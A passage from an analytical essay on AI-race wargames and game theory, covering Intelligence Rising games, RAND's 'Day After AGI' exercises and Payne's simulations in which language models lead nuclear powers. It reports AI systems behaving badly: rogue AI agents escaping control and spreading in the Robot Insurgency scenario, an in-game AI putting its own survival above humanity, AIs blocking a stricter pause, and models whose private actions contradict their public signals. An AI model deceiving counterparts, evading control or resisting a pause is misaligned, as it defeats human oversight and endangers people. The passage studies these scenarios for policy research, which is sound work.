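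Kokotajlo has since moved towards having the leader act before it negotiates. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he favours the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States can show restraint without losing much of its lead, and China does not have to trust a promise. But if Chinese companies can advance on their own, the policy gives them time to catch up without China conceding anything.

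### The Singapore Agreement

In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the teams signed an agreement and then broke it. They called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they had negotiated much of it. Gruetzemacher, who facilitated the game, and players from the American, Chinese and Alphabet teams each wrote an account of it, so readers can compare what they knew and wanted.

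The American team began by proposing a modest pledge to put all safety research in the public domain. Over about six years of game time, it worked up to a near-complete halt in research on AI capabilities. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and both companies would turn to safety. China gave up some of its cyber power to monitor Tencent, which helped win American support, but neither government had a right to check the other's company. Gruetzemacher noted that the early agreement had no arbiter and gave governments no assurance of oversight. It also left out companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, which continued the banned research.

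Negotiations did have one good effect, which was to help end a confrontation near Taiwan. The fighting had got out of hand, with ships sunk on both sides, and Gruetzemacher ruled that AI talks could not continue that round. China then backed down, and there was no wider war.

The Chinese player had meanwhile been building cyber power in secret. He had planned from the start to seem agreeable, move towards the American position in small steps and use the talks as a distraction. A team won if it stayed three points ahead of every other team in one kind of power for a round, and China was getting close. An American draft of the agreement would have banned hacking and taken a point of cyber power from China. The Chinese player left that line out when he copied the text into a new version, and the American player, under time pressure, signed without noticing. Losing one point might not have made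 much difference, since China later used seven in a single attack, but the ban would have made that attack an open breach of the agreement.

When the Americans realised how close China was to winning, one of them told Alphabet that the government would ignore any research it did into autonomous cyber weapons. That alone would have broken the agreement, but Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. It did so in public, because its player had not understood how secret actions worked. The American team did nothing, having already used both its actions for the turn and with about two minutes to respond.

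In one game, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the company's attempt at AGI failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. China still prevailed, spent years checking the safety of its own AI, deployed it successfully and established Chinese-led communist rule over the world.

Gruetzemacher, the facilitator, reports that Alphabet broke the agreement unilaterally. Only the players' accounts show that the American government had first approved a smaller breach. Someone who read only the facilitator's account would conclude that a company had escaped its government's control, which is only partly true. This is a reason to be careful with the larger record, which mostly lacks players' accounts.

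According to the accounts, the American player wanted to stop China winning through cyber power. Alphabet worried that a company outside the agreement would get to transformative AI first, and thought it should be the one to build it because it had done the most safety work. Both fears were at least partly about things the agreement did not cover. Inspectors at Alphabet and Tencent would not have relieved them, because they would not have seen China's cyber forces or OpenAI's research. Broader membership and a limit on cyber power might have helped more than stricter checks on the two companies.

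The game is not good evidence about Beijing. The man playing China had played before, asked for the role, and expected his opponents to be kind people who wanted a happy ending. He hoped that outmanoeuvring them would teach people in AI safety to be more careful with ruthless partners. The American player admitted switching between playing a realistic administration and playing an altruist who had got into government. The online format may also have affected play. Gruetzemacher later told Axios that people in online games tend to lose interest or answer emails, although he found this game the most entertaining he had run since moving online.

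### Pauses without enough behind them

A second table of the same exercise at The Curve did produce a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who played OpenAI, reports in *AI 92 behind the curve* that the pause came at the end and "wasn't sufficiently rigid to actually work at that point". He does not say who proposed it or what checks it included, and he thinks the AIs would have prevented a stricter one. The game ended well because the dice had given the AIs excellent values at the start. In Adler's game, the dice produced an AI that put its own survival above doing right by humanity, so a pause that loose would presumably have ended badly.

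Mowshowitz came away thinking that everyone will hand decisions to AI because their rivals will, unless they can all agree not to. His team once took its worries about alignment to the American president, but she was busy with geopolitics and did not reply. Third parties also had little influence. The player for NATO and other American allies kept joking about how the allies had made themselves mostly irrelevant.

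In Labenz's game, the demand for restraint came from inside a company. He played the safety teams and asked OpenAI for speed limits on AI progress, threatening to go to Congress if it refused. OpenAI refused, arguing that China would win. The safety teams had little leverage because the AI was passing their tests and showed only some odd behaviour that nobody could explain. Some of the staff left and raised the alarm, others stayed, and Congress formed a committee that did little. Labenz does not mention anyone asking China whether it would accept the same limits. To answer OpenAI's objection, the safety teams most needed a matching Chinese limit and some way to check it, which they could not supply themselves.

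A pause between states also failed in a game played in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds of an adapted *AI 2027* exercise in three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, and American companies reached AGI after the second round. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports. China sped up its own chip production and made a deal with the European Union for components. The race between the two countries escalated, an agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, and China began stockpiling food for a war.

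That is almost everything the organisers report about the agreement. They do not say who proposed it, who signed it, whether anyone could check it or which side broke it. The write-up also does not establish whether the chip controls came before the breach, so we cannot tell whether they caused it. The organisers were interested in animal welfare and say that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. They also caution that they had to simplify a great deal and that the game's quality was limited by how well players could think like their characters. Their earlier games had also ended in escalation between the United States and China, but the repetition adds little evidence because those games came from the same organisers and used related materials.

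The Warsaw game is more informative about how quickly leverage can disappear. Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, until the company had AGI and no longer needed them, and the American government ordered it to fire them. A state whose bargaining power depends on supplying engineers, components or a market might lose that power in the same way, so it would do better to negotiate while the leader still needs what it offers.

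### What an offer could put on the table

Other exercises use verification for a different purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a crisis simulation about Chinese AGI, with players representing American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. The teams worked with incomplete information and argued over how to verify their intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the threat. In such a crisis, an inspection offer could be valuable before anyone discusses a cap, because Washington would want to know whether the Chinese system existed and Beijing could ask for something in return for letting it find out.

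A game by Contrary Research comes closer to such a trade. Its five teams submit secret moves over six rounds, each covering about six months, and an AI works out the results. One sample move in the rules is a testing treaty with China that exchanges shared red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, for transparency about computing power. The move is only a suggestion, and there is no record of how a Chinese team responded to it. But it is the kind of offer that "Optimal China" lacked, since an American government that isn't afraid of AI might still want to know how many chips China has.

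## RAND exercises with a simulated National Security Council

Before Beijing can believe or reject an American offer, someone in Washington has to suggest it and persuade colleagues who might prefer to race. RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants play cabinet-level advisers to the US president and nobody plays China, deal with that earlier stage. (Breakwater, a separate RAND simulation, has two players.)

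### How RAND records a discussion

RAND used this kind of exercise long before it worked on AGI. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about information warfare during a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995 and revised along the way. The method, called "The Day After", came from earlier studies, many of them on nuclear proliferation.

In the AGI version, participants need no preparation. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and politics and technology are much as they are today, apart from any changes described in the scenario. Participants represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it, and they discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. The crisis usually gets worse in the second of the two turns, and at the end the facilitator asks the group to reconsider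 its first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

Note-takers record the needs participants state and those the discussion only implies. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and sort them under three headings: the issues on which decisions depended, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wanted the government to write in advance.

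This suits RAND's aim of preparing the government for a crisis, but it is a poor way to keep track of offers. If one participant suggested inviting Chinese inspectors and the group dropped the idea after five minutes, it might appear in the notes only as a wish for international cooperation. It is also hard to tell whether a group that discusses cooperating with China thought of the idea itself or found it in the staff papers that RAND wrote.

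RAND has also published findings from only some of its sessions. Its web page about the programme, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, while the after-action reports on three scenarios (Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift) cover 20 runs in total. Gregory Smith co-wrote all three reports.

### Two Moonshots

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

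Smith and colleagues report that participants disagreed. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Participants often called for capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance.

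An entente could be anything from a hotline to a compute cap with inspectors in both countries' data centres. The published summary of the six runs does not give the entente's terms, so the summary isn't evidence for any particular kind of restraint offer. It does show that some participants playing American officials would accept a disadvantage to get a deal. In the Intelligence Rising games, by contrast, no team held back when it could deploy. One reason may be that in RAND's format no Chinese team can take advantage of American restraint in the next turn, so recommending restraint carries no risk.

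Participants in both turns had to judge technical claims that they could not easily check. China's 12-month timetable implied a claim about how fast its AI could improve, and the American company had its own reasons to claim it had reached AGI. Girven lists "credible technical verification" among the common themes of the six runs. Here the phrase probably refers to checking whether a claimed capability is real, rather than whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

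A government that cannot tell whether a domestic company has built AGI would struggle to define a limit on AI capability, let alone detect China exceeding it. A compute cap would avoid part of this problem because compliance could be checked by counting chips. But the cap would only limit future training, so it would do little to reassure participants worried about a company that already claims to have AGI.

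### How long a lead would last

Participants' recommendations also depended on whether they thought the first country to develop AGI would keep its advantage. They debated exactly how a Chinese lead would endanger American security, and they wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether such a lead would last. According to Smith and colleagues, this judgement affected how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

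In an invented example, a participant values reaching AGI first at 100 if the lead lasts and 10 if it fades, and values an entente at 40. Coming second and losing control of the AI are both worth nothing, and a race carries a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States is certain to win the race, racing has a higher expected value than the entente when the chance that the lead lasts is above about 38%. That threshold rises to about 88% if the United States has only an even chance of winning.

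In the second turn of Two Moonshots, an American company claims to have reached AGI, which makes an American win look more likely just as the group is deciding what to recommend. This timing may have made an entente harder to defend. RAND could test this by having a Chinese company make the claim in half of the runs.

The participants who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response. In principle, such an advantage gives someone who is unsure of winning a reason to want a deal, because it makes defeat worse as well as victory more valuable. These participants may have been confident that the United States would win, or they may have expected China to break any deal. An offer of inspections from Beijing could help with distrust of China, but would do little to persuade someone who expects to win anyway.

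Participants also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Someone who thinks of AGI as a system that can rapidly improve itself might expect to have weeks to act, while someone who thinks of it as software that can do most office work might expect years. The aggressive response would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. A hurried government would also have trouble setting up an inspection regime, so the participants most worried about a Chinese lead would have had the least time to arrange checks that might have reassured them.

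RAND has since studied whether a lead in AI would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary economic gains from self-reinforcing advantages. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AGI takes. The paper presents this strategy as a way neither to win the race nor to slow it, so it might suit a president who cannot tell whether a lead would last. The perceived benefit of moving first is also one of the main inputs to RAND's formal model of the race.

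### Robot Insurgency

Unlike Two Moonshots, in which everybody knew who the rival was, Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin. Vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems malfunction across the United States, 26 people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, in the second turn, the group learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

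RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. Eleven of the officials took part in the fourth run, which had no analysts, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. The four runs are therefore not exact repeats, but any view that came up in all of them had support from people with very different experience of government.

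Participants' views on cooperating with China depended on who was responsible for the attack. Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four runs considered cooperation vital once they knew they faced a rogue AI, because they would need Beijing's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. If terrorists had been responsible, participants would have wanted China in a broad coalition. If China had been responsible, they would have regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait.

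Participants wanted international help partly because of the exercise's design. RAND deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI, and the second turn presents a threat to every country. The more useful finding is that participants saw cooperation and confrontation as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise forces against China around Taiwan while asking it to collaborate closely against the AI.

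Smith and colleagues record no proposal for inspections, a compute cap or joint monitoring in any of the four runs. This may be partly because a cap on training would have done little about agents that already existed. In every run, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan for developing these rapidly under attack. A compute cap would have hindered that work unless it exempted defensive projects, and inspectors might struggle to tell a model trained for cyberdefence from one trained for attack.

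An agreement to switch off infected systems would have suited the crisis better, but the United States might not have been able to keep it. Participants in all four runs doubted that the country could carry out a large domestic shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that built and ran those systems, some of which were foreign companies. Even if the Chinese government believed that an American promise to shut down infected data centres was sincere, it would have had reason to doubt that the United States could keep it.

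### How doubt about the attacker blocks an offer

The first turn shows why a group can end up never making an offer. The group faces an attack with several suspects, each of whom would call for a different policy towards China. Until it knows more, it looks for measures that make sense whoever is responsible. The "no-regret" options that participants identified included strengthening defences around critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The United States could begin all of these without asking China for anything.

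Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. Beijing could then see a show of force before it received any offer. Chinese leaders who knew they were innocent might think the United States was preparing to attack them.

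A committee can decline to cooperate with China even if it thinks China is probably innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperating gains the United States 10 points if a rogue AI is responsible but loses it 30 if China is, because American experts would be showing the attacker their defences. Cooperation is then worth trying only if the chance that China is responsible is below 25%, so a committee that puts the chance at 30% will make no offer. Better evidence about who was responsible could change that decision, even if the committee's attitude to China stayed the same.

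Participants wanted a way to trace an AI agent's origin or owner quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Both would matter even after participants knew the agents were acting on their own. If an agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for instance, the American response would probably depend on whether Beijing had admitted or hidden the escape.

Uncertainty can lead to caution instead of aggression. The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted a report on a set of cyber crisis games in which doubt about whether a government was behind an attack made responses slower and more tentative. Hesitation might leave time for an offer, but a hesitant committee has trouble agreeing on one, and in Robot Insurgency the AI would have continued to spread in the meantime.

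In RAND's scenario, participants learn after a week who was responsible. Real governments would probably not get such a clear answer, and the United States and China would both have to accept the same explanation to cooperate. A Chinese committee would have faced the same problem, with the United States among its suspects. If Washington announced that a rogue AI was responsible, Beijing might wonder whether this was a cover story for an American weapon.

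An inspection offer might help here, although the participants do not appear to have considered one. If Washington let Chinese experts examine records from a compromised American data centre and asked for the same access in return, each side would get evidence about the cause before having to trust the other. An innocent government would have some reason to agree, but it might refuse to avoid exposing military secrets, so a refusal would not prove much. A guilty government could also agree and supply false records. The offer would have to be narrow enough not to show a possible attacker how the network was defended.

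Participants in all four runs proposed a more modest step, setting up a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis. Officials who already knew each other and had discussed the threat could then coordinate more quickly. In one run, the group pointed out that the channel might need its own secure equipment, because the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. In the real world, U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

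### Later exercises in the United States and Europe

In the Viral Uplift exercises, the danger came from people misusing AI. Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran this scenario ten times with 119 participants and published the findings in April 2026. Smith and colleagues report that participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

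Their answer would affect whether a restraint offer was useful to them. Someone who sees the models themselves as the danger has a reason to seek limits that also cover China, while someone more worried about particular groups may prefer to put the effort into finding them. Participants did ask for "proliferation monitoring", but the summary lists it alongside more intelligence and counterintelligence work, which suggests that they meant US monitoring of others rather than joint monitoring with a rival.

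European officials had similar trouble with information and timing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three Day After sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-backed developer, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. Anyone could download its weights, which removed the leverage the government had over the first developer.

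The officials could not independently assess how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. A government in that position would find it hard to promise another state that the model was safe, or that the company had stopped training a more dangerous one. Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants wanted frameworks they could activate quickly, and debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The American groups faced much the same choice when they did not know whether China was the attacker or a possible partner.

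Related work by other institutions adds little on restraint offers. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and urges governments to immediately start assessing the most challenging scenarios. The Hoover Institution held a public panel in October 2025 on how AI might calm or escalate a crisis between the United States and China, but the speakers discussed scenarios rather than playing them out.

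CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has proposed an exercise that could be more useful. It would test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese AI development. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China and a way to track the inputs to AGI, but an exercise confined to intervention would leave out diplomacy, the obvious alternative. The organisers could present participants with a Chinese inspection offer just before they decide whether to intervene, and ask what the inspectors would have to find for the United States to call it off.

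## Experiments with people and language models as rivals

RAND's committees have no rival to respond to an offer, and role-plays with a rival change too much between runs to show why an offer failed. This problem is common in wargaming. Reviewers writing in War on the Rocks found that most of the self-described analytic wargames they examined lacked sufficient control runs.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on inspection offers in an AI race. The closest substitutes are laboratory games played for money, which vary what players can find out about each other, and simulations in which language models act as heads of state. The simulations have more detailed crises but include little that resembles verification.

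RAND announced Breakwater in April 2026. Two players run rival AI powers in it, so it may eventually provide evidence on such offers. The web page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* does not mention it, and there seems to be no public account of its moves or results, so it is unclear whether a player can offer inspections or open its own programme to the other side.

### Inspection and noise in the laboratory

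Experimenters often model an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game repeats, players can reward or punish earlier choices if they know what those choices were.

In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) added inspections to this game. Before the move that decided the payoffs, a player could ask to inspect the other's level of armament, and the other could refuse. Players could also launch a "sudden death" surprise attack. Pilisuk was interested in how players used the chance to inspect to communicate their intentions.

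Players may not always be able to tell why a rival asks for an inspection. The rival may want reassurance before disarming, or may want to know whether an attack would succeed. Agreeing could show good faith, but it could also show the rival that the host is weak. Offers of AI inspections have the same problem, which is a reason to let inspectors count chips without learning how the host protects its model weights.

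In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players saw the same unreliable signal about how they had played, and varied how noisy that signal was. Subjects earned less as the noise increased. They earned less than the maximum that self-interested players should in theory be able to sustain when there was little noise, but more than it when there was a lot.

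The subjects did not take full advantage of good monitoring, but they coped better with bad monitoring than theory predicts. The first result suggests that better monitoring would help an AI agreement, though governments might still not reach the best deal it allows. The second is encouraging but may not carry over to governments, because a government that trusts the wrong rival in an AI race could lose its independence, while a subject who trusts the wrong person loses only a little money.

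False alarms can end an agreement that both sides are keeping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors report every month, each report has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting a breach, and the agreement ends at the first alarm. The agreement would then have only a 54% chance of lasting a year, even if both countries complied. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance would be 89%.

Waiting for a second alarm would prevent many of these breakdowns, but it would also give a real cheat another month. The strategy that best fitted Aoyagi and Fréchette's data depended only on the most recent signal. If governments behaved like that, one alarming report could outweigh years of clean ones.

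A third experiment, reported in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009), examined a different kind of uncertainty by comparing the ordinary game with one in which losses were possible rather than certain. It varied the probability of loss and whether players could learn what their counterpart had done. The second version is closer to AI safety, where a careless developer may avoid disaster several times. If each unsafe project had a 20% chance of causing a disaster in a given year (another invented figure), a country could run one for three years and still have a 51% chance that nothing went wrong. Its rival could not infer from the absence of a disaster that the country was keeping its promises, and would need to see what it was doing.

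The stakes in these experiments are money rather than AGI, and the players do not get better at cheating over time, whereas parties to an AI pause probably would. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that as computing power grows during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9.

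### Language models as heads of state

Researchers can run the same crisis repeatedly with language models, without assembling a new group of officials each time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an early example from 2024, in which Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated countries that could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. The position paper concludes that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if militaries deployed such models. The simulation does not support so strong a claim, because escalating in a crisis is different from breaking an agreement.

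*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The players advised the US president over two moves, including on the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. The players were all on the American side, as in RAND's exercises, and the models are long out of date.

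In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

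The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see, with 0 for a return to the starting line, 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

A model could therefore announce restraint, but its rival could check this only after the model had acted, which was too late to prevent a surprise. None of the three steps in a turn let either side inspect the other's preparations.

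The check was also noisy. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to that model. Such accidents happened in 86% of games. A state that had kept its word could appear to have cheated, as a government might if one of its companies secretly started a banned training run.

### How far the announcements could be trusted

Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 managed 72–75%, while Gemini managed only 50%.

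These averages are not a good measure of whether a rival should believe an offer of restraint, because they count both threats that a model did not carry out and attacks that went beyond what it had announced as mismatches. Only the attacks would harm a rival that had relied on a promise to hold back.

Payne found that for actions below 200 on the scale, Claude matched its signal 84% of the time and exceeded it only 3% of the time. It exceeded its signal 70% of the time for actions between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time for actions above 500. Its rivals could see this pattern in their record of earlier turns but did not adapt to it.

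In Payne's games, Claude's good behaviour at low stakes was a poor guide to its behaviour at high stakes. This casts doubt on the idea that small agreements build the trust needed for larger ones, although Avin and colleagues found that cooperation in their role-plays went better when it began early and then expanded. A country that kept a modest promise to share safety research might still break a compute cap just before AGI, when cheating would gain it much more. Verification would have to become stricter as the stakes rose, even if the other side had a perfect record.

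In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its rivals generally believed it. They escalated because they did not expect it to respond, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models. In one of them, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 kept making strong conditional statements and then acting less forcefully than it had said it would.

GPT-5.2's rivals expected it to hold back, but apparently didn't expect it to retaliate if they took advantage. An American offer to pause could fail in the same way if Beijing was sure Washington would pause but doubted it would ever restart. Inspectors in China could report a breach to Washington, but this would deter Beijing only if it expected Washington to respond.

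Even two sides that find each other credible may escalate. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 and its copy also rated each other highly, but their game lasted the full 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

### Deadlines and concessions

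In the Intelligence Rising games, it was hard to tell whether agreements collapsed because the session was ending or because transformative AI was close. Payne's simulation gives some evidence about the first explanation, because 12 of its games had a stated deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons, or escalated further, in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of the open-ended ones.

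The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. But it is at least plausible that a known end date, such as the expiry date of an AI pause, makes restraint less reliable.

One deadline game also shows how bluffing can make later announcements less believable. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a move at level 350 but made one at level 80. On turn 19, it announced an expanded nuclear campaign, at level 725, and chose that move. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2's moves had so often differed from its announcements. An accident then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

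Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, but GPT-5.2's last announcement was accurate. GPT-5.2 had bluffed earlier, so Gemini expected less than it threatened. A government that does not carry out its threats may likewise not be believed when it sincerely offers to stop.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times out of about 650. When the models de-escalated, they used less force but conceded nothing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that China could have forced a pause in "Optimal China" by making it dangerous to refuse.

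Payne suggests that training may make concessions unlikely, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. The way the games ended may be a simpler explanation. Every game had a winner, even one that ended in strategic nuclear war. A concession helped the rival win, and the players had no shared disaster to avoid, such as losing control of AI. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about AI agreements, even though such experiments have produced alarming headlines, as Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*.

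### Cooperation with conditions

A model that will not make concessions in a crisis might still accept an arms control agreement in calmer times. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 25 arms control scenarios, varied which country each model was advising, and asked every question five times. In one scenario, a nuclear power faces pressure to join a ban on nuclear tests, and its weapons officials warn that joining would hold back its arsenal. The model must recommend joining or staying out.

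GLM recommended against cooperation 72% of the time and Gemini 69%, while ERNIE recommended cooperation 59% of the time and GPT 56%. All five runs gave the same answer for only 65% of the arms control questions. Llama was also biased towards whichever option came second, choosing it 65% of the time even though the researchers had shuffled the order. An exercise that used a single run of one model to play China could therefore get a different answer to the same offer if it were repeated.

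In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked what the models would recommend instead. On arms control, the models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Some of the refusals in the main study may therefore have been objections to an unconditional agreement. The 24 answers probably covered only three questions, so this is suggestive at best, but it is a good reason to give players more options than yes or no.

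The study cannot show whether a rival would have accepted those conditions, because each scenario ended with the model's answer. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison. Every arms control question included a comment from a domestic official, such as a warning that a test ban might help rivals, and the researchers did not ask the questions without one. These comments may have made the models more reluctant to cooperate.

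Payne's simulation could test inspection offers with fairly small changes. In half the games, a model could invite its rival to see its planned action before either side moved, and in the other half it could only announce the action. If rivals held back more often after inspections than after announcements, that would be evidence that offers are more believable when they can be checked, at least to language models. The games would also need an outcome in which both sides lose, and some human players for comparison.

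## Game theory on when a restraint offer is believed

A rival that plans to cheat may make the same offer as one that plans to comply. If China proposes that both countries stop large training runs, a pause that both observe could make both safer, but China would gain even more by continuing in secret while the United States stopped. Because China has a reason to make the proposal either way, a president who already thought there was an even chance of Chinese compliance has little reason to change that estimate after hearing it.

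*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, argues that leaders can reassure each other merely by saying they intend to cooperate, provided that competitive markets respond with costly adjustments. If an American president announced a compute cap, for example, investors might cancel data centres before Beijing replied. A president who secretly meant to race would want to avoid that, so the announcement would be more credible. This effect would be weaker in a country where the state pays for the data centres, or if investors did not believe the announcement.

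### Kydd's account of reassurance

A sender usually has to sacrifice or risk something to be believed. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) explains that a signal reassures only if an untrustworthy sender would not send it. Trustworthy players can therefore reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, while a hostile player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. In the first round, these payoffs are multiplied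 by a weight, α.

Suppose each player believes the other is benign with probability *t*, which is below one half. Cooperating in the first round brings an expected gain of 2*t* in the second, because a benign rival will then cooperate. A hostile player gives up α in the first round to get this gain, since cooperating leaves it one point worse off whatever the rival does. A benign player gives up only α(1 − 2*t*), because it does better by cooperating if the rival is benign. First-round cooperation therefore identifies benign players when α is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

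If *t* is 25%, the stakes of the first round must be between 50% and 100% of those of the second. Below that range, hostile players cooperate at first to exploit the rival later, and above it, benign players don't dare to cooperate. If *t* is 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. As Kydd claims, a suitable first step always exists, but it is easy to choose the wrong one when trust is low.

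An American government might test Beijing by proposing that each side open one important data centre to inspection before either accepts a cap. The centre would need to be important because a government that planned to cheat would also open one it didn't care about. In Payne's nuclear simulation, Claude kept its word when little was at stake but often broke it once the stakes rose, much as a hostile player would in Kydd's model.

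Offensive realists, who argue that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that suitable first steps exist in practice. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory and found some support for both sides. Cooperative signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but benign players cooperated much less often than they should have. Even the most credible signals left them quite uncertain. Low initial trust also made cooperation significantly harder, although in the model it should only have required a smaller first step. Governments would face a further difficulty because, unlike the players, they would have no experimenter to set the stakes.

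### A worked example with inspections

A state that offers inspections risks getting caught if it cheats. In an illustrative example, the state receiving the offer gets 3 if both sides restrain themselves and 1 if they race. If it restrains itself while the offering state cheats, it gets −5 if the cheating goes undetected and 1 if inspectors catch it in time. The offering state gets 5 if it cheats undetected, 0 if it is caught and 1 if it races openly.

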